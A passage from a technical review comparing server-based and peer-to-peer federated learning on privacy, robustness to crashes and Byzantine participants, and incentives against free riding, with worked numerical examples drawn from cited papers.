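The slow spread of information that worries Pasquini and colleagues can also protect privacy. An update that reaches a distant participant at 1/54 of its strength, mixed with many others, is easier to hide with noise. In *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, Cyffers and Bellet (2020) turned this idea into a formal guarantee called network differential privacy. Ordinary differential privacy without a trusted coordinator assumes that an attacker sees every message a participant sends. The network version applies the same definition only to the messages that one other participant sends or receives.

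Their simplest example is a running total that travels around a ring while each participant adds its number. Participants see the total only when it reaches them, so only about one participant per lap needs to add noise. With *n* participants, this reduces the typical error by a factor of about √*n*. In the earlier example of 10,000 participants, the error would fall from 100 to about 1, about the same as with a trusted coordinator, without using secure aggregation.

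The guarantee holds only if everyone follows the protocol, encryption keeps participants from reading messages between others, and, in this version, no two participants collude. If the total is 12 when it reaches C and 21 when it leaves, C's two neighbours can work out together that C added 9. Spreading the noise over all participants reduces the problem, but someone between two colluders still has much weaker protection. Cyffers and Bellet also analyse a version in which the total moves to a random participant each time. It tolerates a fixed number of colluders, though with somewhat weaker privacy, and nearly matches a trusted coordinator for some kinds of model training.

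*Network Shuffling* (2022) achieves a privacy gain of the same order by passing reports along random routes, so the recipient cannot tell who wrote them.

In both of Cyffers and Bellet's schemes, only one participant works at a time. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) extends their approach to ordinary gossip averaging, where all participants add noise to their values once and then average with their neighbours. The privacy loss between two participants falls as the distance between them in the network grows. This suits groups whose members trust those close to them more than strangers, as a patient may trust a family doctor more than a regional agency.

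With *n* participants, one that takes part in *T* exchanges learns on average *n*/*T* times less about the others than the usual guarantee without a coordinator allows. With 1,000 participants and 70 exchanges, it learns about 14 times less. The formula gives no gain on the ring of 100, where each participant needs thousands of exchanges to reach agreement. On well-connected graphs, where a few rounds are enough, peer-to-peer learning comes close to the accuracy of a trusted coordinator for the same average privacy loss.

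Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an average is not a guarantee. A direct neighbour receives a participant's noisy value before anyone has mixed it with others, so protection against that neighbour can be no better than the participant's own noise provides. The result therefore helps hospitals a lot if they worry about distant members, but not if they worry about their neighbours.

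These proofs do not contradict the attacks, because the proofs require noise and Pasquini's main experiments used none. Without noise, distance weakens a trace but does not set a limit on what someone can learn from it.

### Who sees what

Removing the server can improve privacy for a group that fears the server more than its own members, provided the group controls which members communicate with each other. If the group fears its members, it does better with a server, and secure aggregation can then also limit what the server sees. In every arrangement below, all participants see the final model, which can reveal whether a given record was used in training unless the training included noise.

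| Arrangement | What participants must trust | What one curious party sees | What collusion adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | The server | The server sees every update; a participant sees only the global model | Nothing that the server does not already have |
| Server with secure aggregation | The server, not to invent participants; enough others, to stay honest | The sum of the updates | One participant's update, if the server and all the others collude |
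| Averaging among neighbours | Each neighbour | Each neighbour's model, in every round | More models to subtract, and so exact gradients |
| Neighbours with secure aggregation | Neighbours, not to pool their sums | A weighted sum, or a single model if there is only one neighbour | Individual models, if the sums differ enough |
| Split updates (ERIS) | Aggregators, not to pool their parts | One part of every update | More parts, up to the whole update |
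| Running total on a ring, with occasional noise | Everyone, to follow the protocol and not to collude | Noisy totals | The exact contribution of anyone between two colluders |
| Each participant adds full noise | Nobody | Noisy updates or models | Nothing beyond the limit set by ε and δ |

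## Which arrangement withstands failures and attacks

Without a server, no single machine can stop everyone's training by crashing, but no participant sees all the models, so a false one is harder to recognise. Which arrangement holds up better depends on whether machines break down, participants leave and return, or Byzantine participants send false models. Defences against bad participants do not stop a malicious coordinator.

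### Machines that stop

Gabrielli and colleagues and *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* both object that a server is a "single point of failure". This is a good argument against having only one server, but a group can run two. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year instead of three and a half days. Real servers are less independent, because they may share a software bug, a power supply or an operator that runs out of money. If both fail, the participants still have the last global model they received, and a replacement server can continue from it, so an hour without a server delays training by little more than an hour.

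A peer-to-peer network has no central machine, but it can split. If hospitals A, B and C are connected in a line and B crashes, A and C can no longer reach each other. In a ring of 100 participants, two random crashes split the network 98% of the time, since it stays whole only if the two were neighbours. Denser networks are much safer. If each of 100 participants has four random neighbours and ten participants crash, a given survivor loses all its neighbours only about once in 18,000 cases. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) explains that information can then travel along other paths.

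Experiments mostly support the view that peer-to-peer learning withstands failures. *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption* (2024) tested three levels of disruption and found peer-to-peer learning "remarkably robust to failures", even though losing a participant can mean losing both its links and its data.

*FLAIR* (2026) presents a system that groups participants into changing clusters, and tests it with 80% or 90% of them failing. The table shows how many rounds the system needed to reach 80% accuracy. Without failures, accuracy settled at about 90%.

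| Type of failure | 80% fail, long rounds | 80% fail, short rounds | 90% fail, long rounds | 90% fail, short rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent crashes | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Temporary crashes | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Random dropouts | 4 | 39 | 12 | never |

Random dropouts did the most harm, probably because the set of active participants kept changing. The paper concludes that accuracy stayed above 85% in every scenario, but the last entry contradicts this.

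*HEAL* (2026) describes a compromise in which 100 simulated participants each send their model to one of five hubs. In recognizing handwritten digits, it reached 99% of federated learning's accuracy. Federated learning scored 97.4% and gossip learning 71.0%. Training continued when 20 participants, one hub or all the hubs crashed. The paper reports accuracy after these failures as "at most" 98% of normal, presumably a mistake for "at least", since it presents the result as a success.

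### Participants who come and go

When a participant leaves a round of federated learning, the server averages the remaining models. *AuditFL* (2026) tested a system that coordinates rounds through a contract, a program with fixed rules for accepting updates. With 50 participants and simulated failure rates up to 50%, final accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a percentage point of ordinary federated learning. The task was recognising handwritten digits, which half the participants can probably learn almost as well as all of them.

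In a graph, the neighbours of an absent participant must change their weights. Suppose C leaves the ring of four, where each participant gave a weight of 1/3 to its own model and to each neighbour's. If B and D each add C's third to the weight on their own model, the rows and columns for A, B and D still sum to 1, and the three approach their true average. This works only if the participants at both ends of every link notice the absence. If a message is lost in one direction, the total changes, as it did in the earlier example.

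*UnlinkableDFL* (2026) tested arrivals and departures among 32 participants with four neighbours each. A participant that joined in the third round caught up within two rounds, without a restart. When another left after the fifth round, only participants within two links of it lost incoming information, and the loss was temporary. Phones that are offline most of the time are harder to accommodate, and they were the reason the server had an advantage in the longer simulations by Hegedűs and colleagues.

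Neither arrangement can fully replace the data of a participant that leaves for good. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found that with four participants, the global model did much worse on the absent participant's data than on the others'. The gap was smaller when more of the remaining participants had similar data.

Remembering the absent participant's last message doesn't solve the problem. Suppose C leaves at *w* = 1, and the other two hospitals remember that its gradient was −10. C's loss could have been (*w* − 6)², which makes *w* = 4 the best model for all three hospitals. It could also have been 4(*w* − 2.25)², which has the same gradient at *w* = 1 but makes *w* = 2.5 the best model. The other two can't tell which loss C had, so any value they choose will be off by at least 0.75 in one of the two cases.

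*Robust Decentralized Optimization under Node Failures via Adaptive Regularization* (2026) uses this kind of argument to prove a minimum error for methods that keep only such a snapshot. This minimum is smaller if the group is large or the snapshot was taken late in training, when the model is close to the best one. The argument does not depend on the graph, so the same minimum would apply to a server that kept only the last gradient.

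### Robust averaging at a server

A Byzantine participant does more damage than an absent one. Suppose five hospitals report values of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 100 for the same parameter. The mean is 22, far from what any honest hospital reported, but the median is 3. A server can take the median of each parameter separately. It can also use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, giving about 2.67 here. Another rule, Krum, selects a model that lies close to many others.

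These rules stop absurd values more easily than plausible ones. If the fifth hospital reports 3 instead of 100, the value looks normal and the median is still 3, although the four honest reports average 2.5. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) notes that the most effective attackers keep their false gradients within the normal variation between honest ones, so that small errors build up over many rounds. Participants can reduce that variation, and so limit these attacks, by averaging their own gradients over several rounds.

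A server also needs access to the individual reports to take their median, but basic secure aggregation hides them. Using both protections requires a more elaborate protocol.

### When an honest hospital looks hostile

The hospital that reported 100 may be honest. If it is a rehabilitation centre whose patients really stay for 100 days, the best common prediction under squared error is 22, and the median doesn't reflect those long stays. The server receives the same five numbers whether the report is honest or false, so it cannot use a better formula to find out which is true.

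*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a limit that depends on how much the honest participants differ. If *f* of *n* participants are hostile, the server can guarantee a useful result only if

$$\frac{f}{n}\le\frac{1}{B^2+2}$$

*B* measures how much honest gradients differ from one another, relative to the size of their average. When *B* is 0, the limit on hostile participants is half the total. When *B* is 1, a typical honest gradient differs from the average by roughly the size of the average, and the limit is a third. At *B* = 3, it is 1 in 11. Even a server that sees everything may be unable to withstand 10% hostile participants if the honest hospitals differ enough.

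### When a participant's neighbours are hostile

A sparse graph adds a problem that a server does not have. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are hostile and each participant has four random neighbours. A server that collects all the models sees 10% hostile reports. For an honest participant in the graph, the chance that at least two of its four neighbours are hostile is

$$1-\frac{\binom{89}{4}+10\binom{89}{3}}{\binom{99}{4}}\approx 5\%$$

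About four or five of the 90 honest participants have neighbourhoods that are at least half hostile, so taking the median of the four incoming models no longer protects them. If a participant with two hostile neighbours includes its own model, the honest models have a three-to-two majority, but three hostile neighbours would still outnumber the honest models. About 0.3% of honest participants have three hostile neighbours, or one participant in every four such networks. A participant misled by a few hostile neighbours then passes a bad model to its honest neighbours.

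When the number of neighbours per participant rises to ten, the share of honest participants with at least as many hostile neighbours as honest ones falls from 5% to 0.07%.

These figures assume that the attackers are placed at random. If the ten attackers could choose their links, their 40 links could give 20 honest participants two hostile neighbours each. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually treat the attackers' positions as a minor experimental detail and often choose them at random. Tests with random placement probably make sparse graphs look safer than they are.

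### Clipped gossip

He and colleagues designed a form of neighbour averaging that limits how far any neighbour can move a model. In each round, a participant

1. takes a gradient step on its own data and exchanges models with its neighbours;
2. subtracts its own model from each model it receives;
3. shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to that length, without changing its direction;
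4. adds the weighted differences to its own model.

As a formula, the averaging step is

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert w_j-w_i\rVert}\right)(w_j-w_i)$$

Suppose a participant's model is the number 2, and it receives the models 2, 3 and 100. Each of the four models has a weight of 1/4, and the clipping radius is 2. The received models differ from the participant's own by 0, 1 and 98, and clipping reduces the 98 to 2. The new value is 2 + (0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 2.75, whereas plain averaging would give 26.75. Clipping also limits how far an honest outlier can move the model each round, but it doesn't discard the outlier, which a median might do.

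Rules meant to block malicious models can hurt peer-to-peer learning even when there are no attackers. Lie He and colleagues tested a network of two fully connected groups joined by a single link. One group's data contained only the digits 0 to 4, and the other's only 5 to 9. The participant at each end of the link received one model from the other group and many from its own. Three earlier robust rules rejected the outside model, so the first group never learned the other five digits and accuracy stayed at 50%. Their own rule, clipped gossip, did as well as plain averaging.

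The method also performed best in tests with two attackers and nine or ten honest participants. But He and colleagues proved that no rule can protect a badly connected network. Suppose everyone in group X holds 0, and X has one link to group Y and one to an attacker. In one case, Y also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to represent a third group that holds 1. In the other, Y holds 1, and the attacker pretends to represent a group that holds 0. X sees one neighbour reporting 0 and another reporting 1 in both cases, but the true average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Any estimate X makes is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

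Even if the two groups had a thousand members each, a single attacker with two links would be enough to disrupt learning between them. A central server that received reports directly from all 2,001 participants could remove almost all the influence of one false report. Resilience in a peer-to-peer network therefore depends on how much weight honest participants give to attackers, compared with how well the honest participants are connected to one another.

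He and colleagues' method is provably safe, for example, with a spectral gap of 0.35 and 10% hostile weight. The torus of 100 participants had a gap of 0.076 and the exponential graph 0.25, both below the gap in that example even before attackers remove any links. He and colleagues recommend adding random links.

### How many hostile neighbours a graph can tolerate

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, found that the proof for clipped gossip requires a clipping radius that participants could calculate only if they already knew which neighbours were honest. Lie He and colleagues used a practical rule in their experiments but did not prove that it works.

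Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule called CS<sub>+</sub>, which needs only an upper limit, *b*, on the number of hostile neighbours any honest participant has. If all links have equal weight, the radius is the 2*b*-th largest distance between the participant's own model and those it receives. With *b* = 1 and distances of 98, 3, 1 and 0, the radius is 3, so the participant shortens the 98 to 3.

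Their limits depend on *b* and on the algebraic connectivity μ of the graph that remains when the attackers are removed. μ is calculated from the graph's eigenvalues and is small when cutting a few links would nearly split the graph. CS<sub>+</sub> brings honest participants closer to their true average if 4*b* < μ. If 2*b* ≥ μ, no method can guarantee this from *b* and μ alone. The table applies both conditions to several graphs of honest participants. The value for the random graph is a standard estimate for large networks.

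| Graph of honest participants | μ | Hostile neighbours each can have with CS<sub>+</sub> | Most that any method could guarantee against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 100 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Torus of 100 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Random graph, 11 neighbours each | about 4.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Complete graph of 90 | 90 | 22 | 44 |

In a complete graph, CS<sub>+</sub> tolerates hostile participants if they make up less than a fifth of the total, and the theoretical limit is a third. On a ring or a torus, the theory does not guarantee safety against even one hostile neighbour. Some networks beyond the limit may still withstand an attack, because the proof shows only that some others with the same *b* and μ would fail.

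Repeated averaging also gives attackers more opportunities. A server can combine all the models in one step, but neighbours need many steps, and each can add a small error to the average. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this by finding where the graph is most weakly connected and pushing the models on either side apart. In a test on handwritten digits, it disrupted clipped gossip more than older attacks did, but CS<sub>+</sub> withstood it well.

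Later work tries to avoid the limits of a fixed graph. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each participant requests models from a new random sample of the others every round, so an attacker cannot surround a chosen victim for long. The method's advantage over CS<sub>+</sub> and clipped gossip was greatest when participants had few connections. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) uses statistical tests to identify hostile neighbours and cut them off, provided the honest participants stay connected.

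### Scoring neighbours by their honesty

Participants can learn which neighbours to trust instead of limiting every neighbour's influence. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* presents a method called DMTT for moving devices whose neighbours keep changing. Each device sends its neighbours a model and a signed list of the devices it is in contact with.

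The recipient checks whether the sender's list includes it. A list that leaves the recipient out is false, because the sender has just delivered a message to it. Confirmed claims raise the sender's trust score and contradicted ones lower it, with older evidence gradually counting for less. The recipient also tests the model on its own data and rejects any model more than five times as large as its own. It then averages its model with those of up to five neighbours that pass all the checks.

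The main experiments simulated 100 devices that recognised physical activities from sensor data. Between 10% and 80% of the devices were hostile. The hostile devices left honest ones off their lists and added strong random noise to their models. The table shows the honest devices' average accuracy on the smartphone dataset, one of the two used.

| Hostile devices | DMTT | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
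| 10% | 96.0% | about 92% |
| 30% | 93.6% | about 92% |
| 50% | 88.0% | about 92% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 92.7% |

Plain averaging never exceeded 22%, so the checks worked against this attack. But when 40% or more of the devices were hostile, honest devices would have done better training alone. According to the paper's abstract, DMTT beats training alone on both datasets at every level of attack, but the paper's figures support this only for the other dataset, which comes from body-worn sensors.

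The attack was also easy to detect. By the last ten rounds of one run, honest devices had a trust score of about 0.99 and dishonest ones about 0.01. The experiments did not include an attacker that listed the recipient correctly and changed its model only slightly, which would pass the self-inclusion and size checks.

### Voting from the record of who sent what

Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*, propose that participants agree on which models are eligible before they average them. Their system, gspDAG-FL, works in four stages:

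1. Participants pass models to their neighbours, and each recipient rejects updates whose size or direction is unusual.
2. Sender and recipient both sign a short record of every accepted transfer. The records go to a subset of participants called full nodes, but the models do not.
3. Each full node reconstructs the history of the transfers. Since the history shows who had heard of which model, the full node can calculate how everyone would vote without collecting ballots. A model becomes eligible when more than two-thirds of the full nodes confirm it.
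4. Participants test the eligible models they have received on private examples, discard those that behave very differently from the rest, and average what remains.

The last test is necessary because the vote establishes only where a model came from. A participant can put a genuine signature on a model that contains a backdoor. Such a model performs normally until a particular trigger appears. In the experiments, a small white square in the corner of an image made these models classify any digit as 0.

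The agreement is safe if fewer than a third of the full nodes are hostile. The standard test had 15 participants, including two attackers and one that kept resending old updates. The system detected about 96% of the bad models and wrongly rejected about 0.35% of the good ones. With 50 participants and a similar share of bad ones, the system recognised 98.4% of handwritten digits, compared with 95.4% for gossip without these checks and 98.3% for the better of two blockchain systems.

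These are good results, but the design gives up some of the independence of peer-to-peer learning. In the tests, 40% of participants were full nodes, and every participant had to send records to all of them. The mathematical guarantee for the last stage also assumes that honest models behave more alike than hostile ones, so the rehabilitation centre might again be mistaken for an attacker. Taherpour and Wang leave the problem of participants joining and dropping out to future work.

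### A malicious coordinator

Robust averaging assumes that whoever calculates the average is honest. Gabrielli and colleagues note that a malicious server can poison the model. It can ignore a hospital's updates, or replace the average with any other model, and every participant then starts the next round from that replacement. In clipped gossip, by contrast, a hostile neighbour can move a participant's model in each round by at most the neighbour's weight times the clipping radius.

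Backup servers do not help if the same organisation controls them all. Servers run by different institutions can check one another, but a hostile participant could make honest servers disagree by sending each a different update. Such systems usually need more than three times as many servers as there may be dishonest ones, so withstanding one dishonest server takes four in total. If each server also sees individual updates, every hospital has to trust four organisations with its private data instead of one.

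Protected hardware, as in Google's system, makes it much harder for the server to run a different calculation, if the hardware is secure and somebody has inspected the program. Hospitals can also test each global model on their own patients' data and reject a bad one, though such tests would probably not reveal a backdoor.

Rotating the coordinator's job among phones, as in Plexus, still allows a hostile phone to become coordinator and replace the whole model. If 10% of phones were hostile and every phone were equally likely to get the job, at least one hostile phone would almost certainly get it within 50 rounds.

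### A test that could decide between them

Researchers could settle much of this by exposing both arrangements to the same attackers. The test would need about 100 participants with real, heterogeneous data, including ten hostile participants. The server would use its best robust average, and the peer-to-peer group would use CS<sub>+</sub> in three setups: four fixed neighbours, eleven fixed neighbours, and random partners that change every round. The attackers should know which defence they face and be able to choose their positions in the graph. Some should send plausible models or backdoors instead of noise.

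The main result should be the accuracy of the worst-off honest participant, compared with what it could achieve by training alone. If that participant does as well with eleven neighbours as with a server, the local-majority problem is only a reason to avoid sparse graphs. If it still does worse than with a server when attackers choose their positions in the graph, the server has a real security advantage.

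Crash tests should compare the peer-to-peer network with a central server that has a backup, and measure how long each takes to recover. Another test should use a dishonest coordinator to show how much damage it can do, but each group would still have to judge how likely its own coordinator is to be dishonest.

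## What keeps participants honest when nobody can compel them

Participants can harm joint training without being hostile. A hospital may skip the work of labelling scans and still collect the finished model, or it may withhold its best data from a competitor. Robust averaging does little about this, because an update based on very few records can look normal. A coordinator can audit participants and exclude those who cheat, but it cannot force anyone to contribute good data. Without a coordinator, participants must audit and exclude one another.

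### What each arrangement asks people to trust

Removing the server leaves several decisions that somebody still has to make.

| | With a coordinator | Among known peers | In an open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Must combine the models correctly | None | Whoever checks and scores contributions |
| Neighbours | Affect others only through the average | Must send what they really trained | The same, but they are strangers |
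| Software | The server's program and the participants' | The program everyone installs | That program, plus the rules for payment |
| Admission | The coordinator decides | The members decide | Anyone who meets the entry conditions |
| Objective | Usually the coordinator's choice | The members agree on it beforehand | Usually the choice of whoever started the project |

Attested hardware can show which program a server is running, but it cannot show whether a hospital labelled its scans correctly.

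Averaging everyone's loss can favour one participant, which is easy to overlook because an average seems neutral. Suppose the three hospitals whose patients stayed 2, 4 and 6 days minimise their average squared error, but C, the 6-day hospital, measures its error in hours. C's loss is then 576 times as large as it would be in days, and the best common prediction moves from 4 days to 5.99.

Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves that this problem has no neutral solution. With three or more participants, no consistent rule for choosing a model can meet all of these conditions:

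- If one model is better than another for every participant, the rule picks it.
- The choice between two models depends only on how those two perform.
- Changing the scale on which a participant measures its loss makes no difference.
- No single participant always gets its way.

The only rules that meet the first three conditions minimise one participant's loss and ignore everyone else's. Muandet compares federated learning to an election in which participants vote by sending updates, and under these rules the favoured participant is a dictator. Federated averaging avoids this by giving up the third condition, so the hospitals must agree that an error of one day matters as much at A as at C. In a graph, the mixing weights can determine how much each hospital's errors count without anybody noticing, as when B had extra influence because it was in the middle of the line.

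### Free riding

Suppose a hospital gives up 3 units of value to contribute to a model, and each contribution gives 1 unit to each of five member hospitals, including the contributor. A single contribution gives the group a net gain of 2, but the contributor loses 2. If all five contribute, each gains 2. If one stops, it gains 4 from the others' work, while the other four gain only 1 each. Whatever the others do, each hospital is better off by 2 if it contributes nothing. This incentive exists with or without a server, as long as everyone receives the result.

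Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, measured how much data a participant could hold back. Four participants, each with 1,600 handwritten letters for training, wanted a model that was at least 70% accurate on their own test letters. With federated averaging, a participant that used only a quarter of its data still had a 94% chance of reaching this goal by the tenth pass. None could have reached it alone with half of its data or less. With a method that requires more from participants who have not yet reached their goal and less from those who have, that participant's chance fell to 45%.

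An arrangement is stable if nobody can contribute less and still reach their goal. In some problems with *k* participants, even the best stable arrangement needs about √*k* times as much data as the group would need if everyone cooperated fully.

The waste can be much greater when data are heterogeneous, according to *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025). Suppose 99% of hospital A's patients have one disease and 1% have another, and the proportions are reversed at hospital B. If each contributes one random record, the two records cover both diseases about 98% of the time. If B contributes nothing, A needs about 100 records on average to find one case of its rarer disease, and once A has found it, B has no reason to help.

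*Energy Minimization for Participatory Federated Learning in IoT Analyzed via Game Theory* (2025) gives similar results for small connected devices. In the most favourable case, self-interested devices would take part 24% of the time, although 61% would be best for the group. An incentive raised participation to up to 60%.

### Who joins in the first place

Hospitals may also stay out because the common model does not suit their patients. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, compare the cost of training alone with the cost of training in a group of *k*, where everyone has *n* records:

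$$\text{alone: }\frac{a}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{together: }\frac{a}{kn}+|\mu_i-\bar\mu|$$

Here *a* measures how hard the problem is, μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the average of participant *i*'s data, and μ̄ is the group's average. More members bring more records, which lowers the first term, but the gap between μ<sub>*i*</sub> and μ̄ adds error for a participant with unusual data.

If the three hospitals with average stays of 2, 4 and 6 days have 100 records each and *a* is 400, each has an error of 4 when it trains alone. Training together lowers the error to 3.33 for A and C and 1.33 for B, so all three join. With 160 records each, the error is 2.5 for a hospital training alone but 2.83 for A and C in the full group, so only two hospitals with similar patients, such as A and B, will train together. Hospitals with plenty of data therefore have the least reason to join, even though their data would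 help the others most.

In this model, it is also always an equilibrium for nobody to join, because the first to join would have nobody to learn from. A coordinator can solve this problem by contributing some data of its own at the start, and known peers can solve it by agreeing to start together.

Joining is riskier still if participants know how good their own data are but cannot judge anyone else's. Those with the best data gain least from the group and may leave first. Their departure makes the group less attractive to those with the next-best data, who may leave too. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* shows that suitable payments can stop this. Where payments are impossible, checking participants' claims can make full participation an equilibrium again with high probability, though other equilibria may remain.

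### What a coordinator can offer or withhold

A server can discourage free riding by giving a worse model to those who contribute less. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) show in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that if everyone instead receives the pooled model and all records are equally useful, only the participant with the lowest cost per record contributes, and it supplies no more than it would have collected for itself.

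Suppose that labelling one record costs a hospital as much as it would pay for a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and that training on *m* records gives an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√*m*. A hospital working alone stops at 100 records and 75% accuracy, because labelling another record would cost more than the added accuracy is worth. If five such hospitals share all their records, they still collect only 100 in total.

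Karimireddy and colleagues propose that the server give each hospital a model based only on its own data until it has contributed 100 records. Each further record then improves the hospital's model by slightly more than enough to justify contributing it, until the hospital receives the full pooled model. In this example, each of the five hospitals contributes about 243 records and receives a model that is 89% accurate. The threat of a worse model is enough to make them contribute, so the server never has to hand one out.

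The hospitals gain almost nothing compared with working alone, because labelling costs them about as much as the better model is worth to them, though their patients benefit. The scheme also requires a server that follows the agreed rules and has, or can obtain, the cost of a record. The scheme does not detect invented records. Neighbours in a peer-to-peer network would find it hard to copy, because a free rider who receives a poor model from one neighbour may get a good one from another.

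Competitors are also tempted to spoil each other's models. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) considers participants who each want an accurate estimate for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. A participant can add noise to what it sends and then subtract that noise from the average it gets back. In this setting, as long as the others use the average at all, adding more noise always benefits the sender, so honest cooperation collapses.

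One remedy is for the server to fine each participant in proportion to the squared distance between its report and the average, and to split that fine equally among the others. Suppose three firms report 4, 4 and 10. The average is 6, and the squared distances are 4, 4 and 16. If the fine equals the squared distance, the third firm pays 16 and gets back half of each of the others' fines, so it loses 12. The other two gain 6 each. With three participants, any fine above a third of the squared distance makes honesty an equilibrium.

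An honest participant pays nothing on average, but only because the model assumes that nobody knows in advance whose data will be unusual. A rehabilitation centre whose patients stay 100 days would know that its data is unusual, and it would pay every time. Dorner and colleagues also tested fines with neural networks that classified handwriting and social-media posts. When the fines were large enough, participants did best by adding almost no noise, and most honest participants paid little.

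Where payments are impossible, the server can send a noisier result to anyone whose report looks suspicious. The original proof for this method contained an error, which the researchers found while using a language model to help formalise it for the proof checker Lean. A participant who ignored the server's result could send unlimited noise without penalty. The corrected theorem therefore assumes that everyone gives the result at least some weight.

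The fines could work without a server if all reports were public and something, such as a contract or a deposit, enforced participants' promises to pay.

### Repeated exchange between neighbours

Neighbours have a simpler threat, which is to stop sending. Suppose an update costs its sender *c* and is worth *b* to the neighbour who receives it. If A and B exchange updates every round, each gains *b* − *c* per round. If A sends nothing, it saves the cost and gains *b* once, but B sends it nothing from then on. Let δ be the weight A gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperation pays if

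$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta}\ge b,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{c}{b}$$

If an update takes 3 units of effort and is worth 5, A must give the next round a weight of at least 0.6. This weight reflects both A's patience and the chance of another round.

This result assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both hospitals know that training ends after round 100, neither has a reason to send anything in that round. Cheating in round 99 then has no later penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The formula also assumes that *b* stays constant, but updates usually become less valuable as a model improves. Once an update that costs 3 is worth only 2, a hospital has no reason to send it, however patient it is.

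B's threat to boycott A also works only if B can tell a good update from a useless one and A can't get the same information elsewhere. In a dense graph, A can get much of what B knows through C, so B's boycott does little harm unless C joins it. Links that help models agree quickly can therefore weaken the neighbours' main threat. In the group of five, all contributions go to everyone, so members could punish a free rider only by stopping work altogether. That would hurt the honest members too, whereas a server can exclude just the free rider.

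*DICE* (2025) offers a way to judge whether an exchange is fair. Each participant estimates how much a neighbour's updates affect its own learning and compares that with its own effect on the neighbour. If the ratio of the two effects is close to 1, both benefit about equally. A small hospital may honestly contribute all it can and still have a poor ratio, so a strict rule based on the ratio would exclude the members who most need help.

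Participants may calculate less carefully than the formula implies. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) belongs to a line of research in which participants know little about the network and adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they observe. Yi and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of repeated participation did not let participants leave, although leaving is the easiest response to a bad deal.

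### Fake identities, deposits and scores

A boycott works only if the neighbours recognise the offender. In an open network, a participant whom everyone has cut off can return under a new name. If newcomers receive an update before they have to send one, each new name is worth *b*. Hospitals can prevent this by checking who applies, but then somebody has to control admission.

Open networks usually try to make identities expensive. A participant pays a deposit and loses it if caught cheating. If cheating saves 3 per round and a check catches one cheat in five, the deposit must be more than 15 to deter cheating. Honest participants can also lose their deposits when the check makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one honest update in a hundred, a deposit of 15 costs an honest participant 0.15 per round on average, and more if its data are unusual.

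Many such systems keep deposits on a blockchain, a record that many computers store and none can change alone. In public blockchains, the influence of those who approve new entries usually depends on their computing power or the money they have deposited, so splitting one deposit among a thousand false names gains no extra influence. Gabrielli and colleagues treat blockchain systems as one of the two main families of peer-to-peer learning. They warn that peers are responsible for their own security, and list the design of incentives that participants cannot manipulate as an open problem.

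A blockchain can also pay for work automatically. In *DeRelayL* (2026), participants pass a model along and earn coins for their part in improving it. The paper calculates the minimum reward that makes following the rules profitable for each role. The calculation assumes every round adds about the same amount of knowledge, which is unlikely late in training.

A blockchain can prove who sent an update and when, but not that the update is any good. To judge its quality, the group needs a contribution score. The best-known one is the Shapley value, which is the average improvement a participant brings by joining, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) covers it among other techniques.

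Suppose A's data and B's data would each improve a model by 10 points alone, and by 16 together. Each then scores 8. But if B registers a second time with the same data, A's score falls to 7.33 and B's two identities share 8.67, so B earns more without contributing anything new. Scoring also requires test data, and whoever chooses it decides what counts as a contribution. If the test set has no cases of a rare disease, the hospital that treats it earns nothing for those records.

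Deposits, fines and scores bring enforcement back. A participant who loses a deposit cannot refuse to pay, even if no official collects it. Participants accept the rules before they join and may be able to read them in the program, which is better than depending on an operator's goodwill. But somebody writes the program, chooses the test data and decides how to change the rules later. Somebody usually has considerable power over who can help make the combined model, even though nobody has to impose that model on the network.

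### Swarm Learning among hospitals

In 2021, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues, working with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, introduced Swarm Learning, which lets hospitals train a model together without a central server. New members enrol through a private blockchain that admits only approved participants. After each period of local training, the software selects one member to merge everyone's parameters, much as in Plexus. The researchers tested the system on blood samples and chest X-rays for diseases including leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They divided existing data among simulated hospitals, and the joint models generally did better than models trained at a single site.

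In 2022, Saldanha and colleagues applied the method to microscope images of bowel cancer from more than 5,000 patients. They trained models to recognise two genetic features of tumours, using images from patients in Northern Ireland, Germany and the United States, and tested them on images from patients elsewhere in the United Kingdom. The results matched those of models trained on pooled data.

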